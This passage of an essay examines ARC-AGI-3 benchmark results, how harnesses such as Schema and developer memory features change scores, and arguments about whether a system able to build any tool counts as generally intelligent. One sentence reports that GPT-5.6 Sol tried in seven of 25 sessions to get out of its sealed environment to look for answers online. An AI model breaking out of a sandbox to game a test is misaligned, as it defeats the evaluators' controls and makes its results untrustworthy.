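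In one game, for example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange when the player moved it onto a certain square. The key turned blue, so the harness stopped and the model added the effect to its rules.

The model in *Code World Models* also wrote a game's rules as a program, but it received them in words. With Schema, the model has to discover the rules by playing.

The launch post reported a score of 98.98%, which was somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result. The later paper, *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports each model separately and compares Schema with Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses that the models' developers supply. These also let a model keep notes and run code.

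| Model | Developer's coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In ARC Prize's official harness, which has no tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. With Schema, Fable 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

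All these scores come from public games, which anyone can study and which appear easier than the hidden ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize keeps hidden from the public and uses to test companies' models.

### What the program adds

Harnesses like Schema combine several ideas, so a high score does not show which of them matters. Rodionov (2026) acknowledges this about his own earlier agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...*. Zeng and colleagues tested this by changing one part of Schema at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

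| Version of Schema | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% | – |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% | 14.1 |
| No checking against the recorded history | 62.3% | 10.6 |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% | 13.7 |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% | 20.5 |

Writing the rules as a program helped, but stopping a plan at the first wrong prediction helped more. Without this check, the model continued with plans after wrong predictions had shown them to be mistaken. In one level, its plan relied on using refuelling stations more than once. The model continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. With only ten games, some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

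The replays show more directly how a program helps. One level requires the player to move and rotate pieces until their connectors meet. The model with prose notes kept reconsidering how the connections worked and took 1,219 actions. The model with a program listed the arrangements that its geometric rules allowed and finished in 279. Finding a good plan was a separate problem from knowing the rules, as it is in chess. When another level began, a model without the search routine had a program that matched all 252 recorded moves, but it had to plan its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete Schema.

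Schema also works on games that ARC Prize doesn't score. DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of its 21 public games in a basic harness and 19 with Schema. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms and 100 gems. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex. With Schema, it learned early on that the player slides on ice until something stops them, and it wrote this rule in code. About 25,000 actions later, it used the same lines of code to plan a 38-action route through an ice maze in a different room, and every prediction was correct.

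### One model in four set-ups

OpenAI had a different objection to the official harness. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products: one retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

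OpenAI's result and Schema's can be put on one scale, because both teams tested GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the same 25 games.

| Harness | What the model has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | A record of recent moves and short notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Its own earlier reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Codex | Also files, and code that it can write and run | 62.3% |
| Schema | Also checks against the history, search tools and a stop at failed predictions | 96.7% |

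The model's trained weights were the same in all four rows. Memory accounts for 25 points, the move to a coding harness for 24, and Schema's further structure for 34. As in AlgoPilot, the parts may depend on one another, so these amounts are rough.

The developer Jeremy Berman showed in August 2026 that a stronger model needs less of this structure. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 whose title compares the harness to a rope that ties the model down, describes his run. Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a Claude Code environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. He did not tell it to write parsers, simulators or search programs, but Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, totalling nearly 12,700 lines. These included code to read the grid in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and working simulators of the game in nine. Opus 5 scored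 96.2% at a total cost of $540.

凤凰网 contrasts this with Opus 5's official 30.2%, but that score comes from the semi-private games, so the harness does not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same set-up at extra-high effort, compared with 57.4% in the Codex set-up that Zeng and colleagues used. Even among plain coding harnesses, the details can change a score by many points. In seven of its 25 sessions, Sol also tried to get out of its sealed environment to look for answers online. If it had succeeded, its score would not have shown whether it could work out a game by itself.

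### GPT-6 Astra without an interpreter

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, almost solved the hidden games without running any code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, the two settings OpenAI had recommended in July.

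| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large difference in the Standard harness. Oddly, turning reasoning off in the Standard harness gave better results than setting it to low effort. This may be because a model with its hidden reasoning turned off does more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

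Runs with the adapter at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they could finish a game.

Astra's notes in the Standard harness resembled code. Astra invented a compact notation for recording positions, the lengths of mechanisms, the coordinates of controls and the steps of a plan. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. No computer ran the notation, and Astra worked out the consequences of what it had written itself. The models that Tong and colleagues tested often failed to do this with their own Python.

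ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that Alexis Fox and colleagues built. PRO-LONG keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, which the model can search with code. Astra could run its own programs there too, and it made a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one to predict where the patrols would go, and one to check its predictions against the game.

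ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so their results are not directly comparable with PRO-LONG's.

### The results of December 2026

By the end of 2026, several companies' models scored close to 100% with their own memory features, but none did in the Standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that ARC Prize published on 4 December. Together with the earlier scores, they give this history for the semi-private games:

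| Model | Date in 2026 | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the model's Standard score is 81.2%, so the higher figure presumably comes from the adapter. The highest scores rose from 30% in July to nearly 100% in September, partly because the harness changed. Standard scores also rose quickly, from half a percent to 81% in eight months.

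ARC Prize also runs competitions for systems that work offline. Four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won what EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. A year earlier, ARC Prize had announced a winning score of 24%. The winning team that year, NVARC, relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles for training, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet had warned in 2019 that developers could raise a system's skill by using more training data, and this was true of his own puzzles too.

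Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. An earlier Tufa entry, The Duck, won a milestone prize. It used Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run locally, which played by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made The Duck worse, and that the team credits its gains to better base models and to images.

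### Is the harness doing part of the work?

Writing a program is much closer to the skill under test in ARC-AGI-3 than in chess or the Tower of Hanoi, because nobody has published the rules of a hidden ARC game. To write a program that predicts the game correctly, the model has to choose what to try, detect what changed and identify the explanation that fits. ARC Prize meant to test these abilities, and the program records what the model learned. Chollet's definition supports this view because it treats learning a task as arriving at a program that solves it.

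The harness can still supply part of what the test is meant to measure. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and keep acting on it. Schema's designers added a way to check theories against the full history and had the software interrupt any plan that went wrong. A careful player would do both without being told. In Chollet's terms, these habits are priors that the designers built in, and they should count against the system's intelligence score. The search routines are also the work of other people.

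Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and only need the right harness to use it. Their results support this for models as strong as Opus 4.8, since Schema contains no rules for any particular game, but it does not hold for every model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026, even though it had memory and could run code. Three months later, Opus 5 scored 96.2% with tools that were hardly more elaborate, so most of the improvement probably came from the model.

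A high score also may not show whether a model discovered the rules itself. *arc agi arcade* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.6 that won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, then scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Both models played well, but only GPT-5.6 had to work out the games from scratch, so Flash would rate much lower on Chollet's measure for the same skill.

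Astra reached 99.9% without an interpreter, which makes the dispute about programs less important for the newest models. The remaining dispute is about memory. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model itself has to choose what to write down. A shared harness also allows fair comparisons between companies, and its notes are visible, unlike the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries forward.

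OpenAI replies that the test discards a model's reasoning after every move, although models are neither trained nor used that way. For a comparison with people, OpenAI has the better argument. The human testers had no notes, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few written lines, would also need many more moves. The Standard score measures both how well a model takes notes and how well it learns a game.

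### Marcus and the return of symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols. In June 2025 he blamed many of language models' errors, including illegal chess moves, on their failure to build explicit models of the world. The next month, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that models that do better with a code interpreter had proved him right. By the same reasoning, Schema vindicates him even more clearly, because its model of the world is a symbolic program, and replacing that program with prose lowered Opus 4.8's score by 14 points.

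Program search can solve some ARC puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's neural system, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that symbolic and neural methods work better together, and they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

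These results support Marcus's claim that explicit symbols are useful. They give less support to the stronger claim that neural networks cannot form or use such models without separate symbolic machinery. In Berman's run, nobody designed a symbolic component or asked for one. Opus 5 wrote simulators unprompted, though a computer still ran them. Astra did not need a computer to run simulators. Its shorthand is symbolic, as Marcus would expect, but the same neural network wrote it, read it and acted on it.

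### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned more efficiently than the human baseline, and some people took its release as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a step towards generalization, but did not claim Astra was AGI. It had warned at launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

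The games cover only a small part of "any skill". The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, each level has a fixed goal, and everything that matters appears on a small grid. These properties make the games unusually well suited to programs, because a few hundred lines of code can describe such a world completely and a computer can check the description against every move so far. By contrast, a new employee learning to handle an angry customer cannot replay the conversation to test a theory, and two customers may react differently to the same words.

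ARC Prize uses each version of the test to look for things people can do and AI systems can't, and replaces that version once systems catch up. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not only discovering rules a game designer has written.

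## The argument that a system able to build any tool is already general

The systems that solved the ARC-AGI-3 games wrote their programs, or worked out the rules in their own notation, only after they had started to play. This suggests a stronger version of step 2 of the inference from programming to generality. The first version requires a program for every task on a long list. The stronger version requires only the ability to build a new tool for each new task, and a system with that ability seems to need no other.

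### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, developed this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI systems as services, each of which does a limited task for a client, which may be a person or another program. One service translates, another recognises faces, and a third plans a car's route.

Developing an AI system is also a task. It involves finding out what the client wants, then designing, training and testing a system and improving it in use. Drexler expects AI services to take over these jobs one by one. The collection of services will then include one that makes new services, so it can produce a service for any task the existing ones don't cover. The collection can therefore eventually handle any task, even though each service in it may be limited. Drexler calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services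 and says that "comprehensive" here means in effect what "general" means in AGI.

He pictures tasks as points on a surface and services as tiles that cover parts of it. A task that no tile covers goes to a second layer of systems, which learn new tasks quickly because they have learned many similar ones. If these cannot handle it, the task goes to research services that search for new network designs, training methods and data. Each layer can handle more tasks than the one before it, but is slower and more expensive the first time a client needs it.

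Drexler rejects the distinction between learning a skill, which changes the learner, and writing a program, which stores the new ability in a file. In his view, the difference seems important only because people learn inside their own heads. A computer system gains a capability when somebody builds a component that provides it, and the builder need not change. That is reasonable if the question is what the whole system can do, since the system includes the new component. But it shows only that the system has the ability, not what the builder could do alone.

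### Does a collection count as one intelligence?

Drexler thinks the collection has general intelligence without being a single agent. Its members may compete with or criticise one another, and the whole need not pursue any one goal. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues describe something similar, which they call patchwork AGI, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). In their example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures and a fourth to run code that analyses the trend. The first agent then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to corporations and describe AGI in this form as a "state of affairs", not an entity.

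Corporations show that a group can have an ability that none of its members has. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner, though no employee could build one alone. But the financial example depends heavily on the first agent, which has to determine what belongs in such a report, which agents can supply it and whether the pieces fit together. If that agent can do the same for any task, it already has much of the generality that combining narrow agents was supposed to produce.

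Tomašev and colleagues see a related problem with including people in the network. With enough human help, almost any collection of software could do anything, so the claim that it is AGI would be trivial. They therefore count a mixed group as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the people do narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. They propose, as a sign that patchwork AGI has arrived, that networks of agents routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of mental tasks.

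*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human experts, including Kasparov at chess, succeed mainly by accumulating patterns from their own field, and that if this counts as intelligence, so should millions of specialised modules that each excel at one thing. This account fits experts better than beginners. The members of the public who tested the ARC-AGI-3 games had no stored patterns for those particular games, yet many worked out the rules within a few minutes. A collection of specialised modules also needs a way to work out unfamiliar tasks, so Drexler's service for making services matters more than the number of modules.

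### Would a unified agent do better?

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He doubted that the collection would stay ahead, for three reasons:

- Many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and the impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how to split that work between a service for understanding ideas and one for writing essays.
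- People use mostly the same mental faculties for different tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build these once, in one system.
- Somebody or something has to combine the services when a new task arrives, and doing that well takes a broad understanding of the world.

Rohin Shah's LessWrong summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, adds that in image recognition and language processing, networks that learned a whole task at once had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. Shah expected the same pattern here, with services arriving first and a unified agent later outperforming them at most tasks.

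Developments since 2019 support both sides. Drexler wrote when translation, face recognition and game playing each had its own network. Single language models now translate, summarise, write code and hold conversations, much as Ngo and Shah expected. Drexler has kept his general view in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, which treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, with language models among their components. Specialised systems also remain in use where they are much better than general ones. For example, a language model should still use a chess engine to win at chess. *Position* (2026) argues that systems of cooperating agents are a better route to AGI than one ever larger model, partly because no single model leads on every test.

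The collection would be just as general if it lost this competition, because a slow, expensive system that can eventually handle any task has the same range as a fast, cheap one. The slow system would score worse only under definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns, such as Chollet's.

### Language and code as "AGI-complete"

Some people think a system that has one particular skill must have all the others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who co-wrote a 2023 essay declaring that AGI had arrived, has called language an "AGI-complete" task. The term imitates "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for the hardest problems in a class called NP. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class, because mathematicians have shown how to translate every problem in NP into that one.

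People can write about anything, so continuing text perfectly would sometimes require finishing a proof, finding the best move in a chess game or guessing what a jealous brother would say next. Requests for programs can also concern any subject, so perfect skill at either continuing text or programming would require very broad abilities.

The argument has little bearing on skill that is good but imperfect. A solver for one NP-complete problem can solve the others because they can be translated exactly into that problem. Nobody has a comparable way to turn skill at writing text into skill at chess. Language models wrote excellent essays while most of them could not reliably beat a chess player who moved at random. A system with a high average score in programming can likewise fail in whole areas.

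Several companies have built their plans on code. Magic, an American start-up, has said that the most promising path to safe AGI lies in "automating research and code generation". Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, announced in 2025 that it would begin with autonomous coding and expected the necessary advances to carry over to other work on computers. Whether coding skill does carry over has to be measured. These plans do not depend on coding already amounting to general intelligence. A company may choose code because computers can check it, because customers pay for it or because better coding systems speed up AI research.

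### Every computable task has a program

The theory of computation seems to offer a shortcut past such measurements. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any procedure that can be written down as exact steps, if it gets the right instructions and enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages have the same power, and computer scientists call such a system Turing-complete. The argument for generality runs as follows:

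1. Every mental task that people can do is computable, meaning that some exact procedure does it.
2. For every computable task there is a program.
3. A system that can write any program can write that one.
4. So a system that can write any program can do, through programs, every mental task that people can do.

Most researchers accept premise 1. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes an exception, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce. Premise 2 follows from the meaning of "computable".

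The problem is in premise 3, because "can write any program" has two meanings. A person at a keyboard can write any program in the sense that they can type any sequence of characters. But the conclusion follows only if the system can find the right program for a given task. The theory of computation guarantees that the program exists, but doesn't provide a way to find it.

A program for a task can exist and still be extremely hard to find by blind search. A program of 200 characters, drawn from the 95 letters, digits and symbols on an ordinary keyboard, is one of about 10^395 possibilities, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

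In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search procedure that shows how little it means that a system can eventually build any tool. The procedure runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes a test. It solves any problem that has a solution and a reliable test for recognising one. It is also as fast as the best program for the problem, apart from a constant factor, but that factor roughly doubles with each bit of the best program's length. For a program of 100 characters, at eight bits each, the factor is about 10^241.

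A programmer could write Levin's search in a page or two of code. If eventually finding any checkable solution were enough for general intelligence, that short program would have it. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might be enough. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field, including chess, even when given more computing power. Progress has come from guiding the search with good guesses about where to look.

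Language models do make good guesses. GPT-4o found correct programs for half of the public ARC evaluation puzzles with about 8,000 attempts at each, far too few for a random search to succeed. The case for generality therefore depends on how well models guess across a wide range of tasks, which only experiments can establish.

### How hard is it to find the program?

Sceptics used to have a mathematical argument that some searches must be slow. In the problem 3-SAT, a solver gets a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, and must decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Many claims that other problems are hard depended on it.

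The exponential time hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human help. Genewein and colleagues list both results among their examples of what expensive AI runs can now do. Any argument that tool-building must fail because 3-SAT takes exponential time therefore rests on a false premise.

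Other limits remain. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, is still open. A method that is faster than exponential can still be far too slow. One that takes 2^√n steps would need 2^100 steps for 10,000 variables, or about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. Some tasks have been proved hard without relying on any unproved assumption. For example, the time needed to play perfect chess on an n by n board grows faster than any fixed power of n. Turing also proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no tool-builder can have a test that settles every question about its own tools.

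These limits mostly concern the worst cases, and they apply to people too. Nobody plays perfect chess on a giant board, and AGI need not either. The mathematics rules out a system that could build a perfect tool for every task, but it doesn't rule out one that could build good tools for the tasks people face.

The new method for 3-SAT also shows that a program can exist and still be very hard to find. As a mathematical object, the method existed all along, but no computer scientist found it in about 25 years of work on the hypothesis. AI systems did, which is far better evidence that they can find programs than another copy of a textbook exercise would be.

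### Legg and Hutter's measure

A score for generality should reward a system for finding good solutions across many tasks, and Legg and Hutter proposed one. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. A chess program, an exam or an ARC game can all serve as environments. The agent's score is

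Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
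- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

An agent's score under the formula does not depend on how it gets its reward. An agent that uses a program to choose its moves scores the same as one that makes the same moves unaided, as long as it writes the program and acts on the output itself.

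Two invented environments show how a tool-builder and a specialist compare. In the copying game, the environment shows a number and rewards the agent for repeating it, and in the squaring game, for giving its square. Suppose the shortest programs for the two games take 10 and 12 bits, so the weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. The specialist always repeats the number, so it earns every reward in the copying game and none in the squaring game if the numbers are larger than 1. The tool-builder tries answers until it finds the rule, then writes a program and makes no more mistakes. It earns nothing in the first 20 rounds of copying or the first 60 rounds of squaring.

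| | Copying (weight 4) | Squaring (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, any number of rounds | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Tool-builder, 100 rounds | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| Tool-builder, 1,000 rounds | 0.98 | 0.94 | 4.86 |

The totals are in units of 1/4,096. The specialist scores higher over 100 rounds because it is perfect from the start in the environment that counts most, but the tool-builder scores higher over more than 140 rounds. Each further environment with a rule the tool-builder can discover would add to its total and probably add little or nothing to the specialist's, so the full measure, which covers every computable environment, strongly favours a good tool-builder.

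Legg and Hutter discuss the same trade-off using two agents. One quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per round, while the other explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer takes the lead after 640 rounds. Which agent is better depends on how much one values early reward.

The measure does not count the time an agent spends thinking, which matters when the agent builds tools. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits while the agent thinks. A tool-builder is penalized for the rounds it spends learning the rule, but not for the hours it might spend writing code. The ARC-AGI-3 score does not count this time either.

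Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by testing agents on randomly chosen programs in a very simple language. The choice of reference computer also affects the result. If a different computer made squaring the simpler game and swapped the two weights, the tool-builder would win even over 100 rounds, by 2.4 to 1. Genewein and colleagues say theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant in the limit, but it may matter in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify their weights.

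In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, limit how far tools should count. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with what large groups of human experts can do. In theory, people could match an ASI at any task by inventing one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues call this "clearly against the spirit" of their terms, and exclude it by comparing ASI with tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010, which would not be enough to build an ASI.

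If being able to build something that does a task always counted as being able to do the task, any group of researchers able to build an AGI would already count as having all of its abilities. Anyone defining AGI therefore has to specify which tools a system may use, how long it may take to build them and what it may start with.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. These results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, seem to rule out general problem solvers.

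For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain a red or a blue ball, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player opens two boxes and guesses the colour of the ball in the third. Whatever the player sees, two arrangements remain, one with a red ball in the last box and one with a blue ball. Every way of guessing is therefore right half the time over all eight arrangements. A player who writes a program to analyse the first two boxes does no better than one who always says "red".

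The theorem depends on giving every arrangement equal weight, and almost all arrangements have no pattern. With 1,000 boxes there are 2^1,000 arrangements, but fewer than 2^900 programs shorter than 900 bits. So fewer than one arrangement in 2^100 has a description more than a tenth shorter than a plain list of the colours. The tasks people care about come from this tiny, orderly minority. The rules of chess fit on a page, and falling objects follow the same law every time. The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because that measure gives orderly environments more weight.

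The remaining objection is that a successful tool-builder must make assumptions about the tasks it will meet. Language models get many of these assumptions from human writing, so they may build good tools for tasks that resemble human ones and poor tools for others. This limitation matters little if AGI means doing what people can do.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

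Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued over the same point in December 2025. LeCun said in a podcast interview that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot grasp. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

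LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but said this person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He also argued that brains can represent only a vanishingly small share of the possible yes-or-no judgements about an image. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, such a judgement is a function of a million bits, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. LeCun estimated that 3.2 × 10^15 bits would describe every connection in a brain, so brains can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these functions.

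The calculation is correct, but nearly all of those functions are patternless, which is also the weakness of the no-free-lunch theorem. A brain that cannot represent them may still recognise everything worth recognising. LeCun's point about efficiency is stronger. Levin's search can also solve any checkable problem with enough time and memory, so Hassabis's description would fit systems that nobody considers intelligent. Hassabis also points out that people invented chess and built modern science with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is better evidence than Turing-completeness, because it shows what people have achieved in limited time.

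### All or nothing, or a matter of degree?

Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that generality is all or nothing. If so, a single proof that a system can build tools for unfamiliar tasks might be enough to show that it is general. Ruthenis's main analogy is Turing-completeness, which a system either has or lacks. A system that falls just short of it cannot imitate every other computer, as a Turing-complete one can. He argues that people are general in a similar way. They can form a concept of any mathematical object, and they can treat a mass of traders as "a market" and reason about it without following each trader. With pen and paper, they can also study systems too large for their memory.

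Ruthenis does not think Turing-completeness is enough. In the discussion below the post, he says a universally capable system needs both a way to model any new environment and a general method for using such models to plan. A system might have only the first, in which case it could model an unfamiliar environment correctly but not work out what to do there. By this standard, a coding agent that can write a simulator of anything is only partway to generality.

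Readers of the post challenged its sharp line between general and non-general systems. One accepted that universality is either present or absent but expected the underlying abilities to improve gradually, so that nothing dramatic would happen when a system crossed the threshold. Another pointed out that some animals are plainly cleverer than others, which is hard to explain if general intelligence has no degrees. Ruthenis also allows that people who share the general ability differ in working memory and in how often they use that ability, and that a "weak" AGI might behave almost exactly like a capable system that is not an AGI.

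This concession makes the threshold hard to use. Ruthenis believed that the language models of 2023 only combined abstractions they already had. He thought a modest scientific discovery would not prove otherwise, because a model might reach it by joining two distant ideas from its training. A very large discovery would be better evidence, but most people could not make one either. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a large discovery, since it overturned an assumption behind many other results, but a defender of the sharp threshold could still say that it joined known ideas, and there is no agreed test to settle whether it did.

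Legg and Hutter measure generality on a continuum. Genewein and colleagues rely on this when they decline to draw an exact line between AGI and ASI. They also warn that real systems may be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. The view that generality comes in degrees is compatible with the view that it is all or nothing if the two describe different properties. Turing-completeness is all or nothing, but even a laptop has it, apart from the limit on its memory. The argument from tool-building depends on the skill of finding good programs quickly, which comes in degrees.

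### Tasks that leave the tool-builder little to work with

Many tasks come without a written specification. A woman who asks for a eulogy for her mother may want her two estranged brothers to be able to sit through it, but may not say so. Drexler's collection includes services that interpret requests, ask for clarification and predict what people will approve of, so a missing specification doesn't rule out success. The ARC-AGI-3 games also came without instructions, and the best systems worked out the goals. But the games signalled when a level was complete, and the woman's request provides no such signal. Most of the work of writing the eulogy is finding out what the family needs, and little of it is programming.

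Success at other tasks can't be checked, at least not in time. In the comments on Shah's summary, the writer Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to train on, and a new technology may not resemble them. One could use a general-purpose reasoner instead, but Dai argued that it could then replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he had no detailed answer.

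Dai's question shows that the argument is circular. A tool-builder that can test its tools can start with poor guesses and improve them, as Greenblatt's method did on the ARC puzzles. But a test that depends on what happens to an economy over the next ten years gives only one result per decade. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on even a superintelligent system, since experiments that simulation can't replace run at the speed of the real world. The builder therefore has to get the tool nearly right on the first attempt, which requires the judgement that the tool was supposed to supply. Training a service to predict which forecasts people will approve of does not solve the problem, because people often approve of forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

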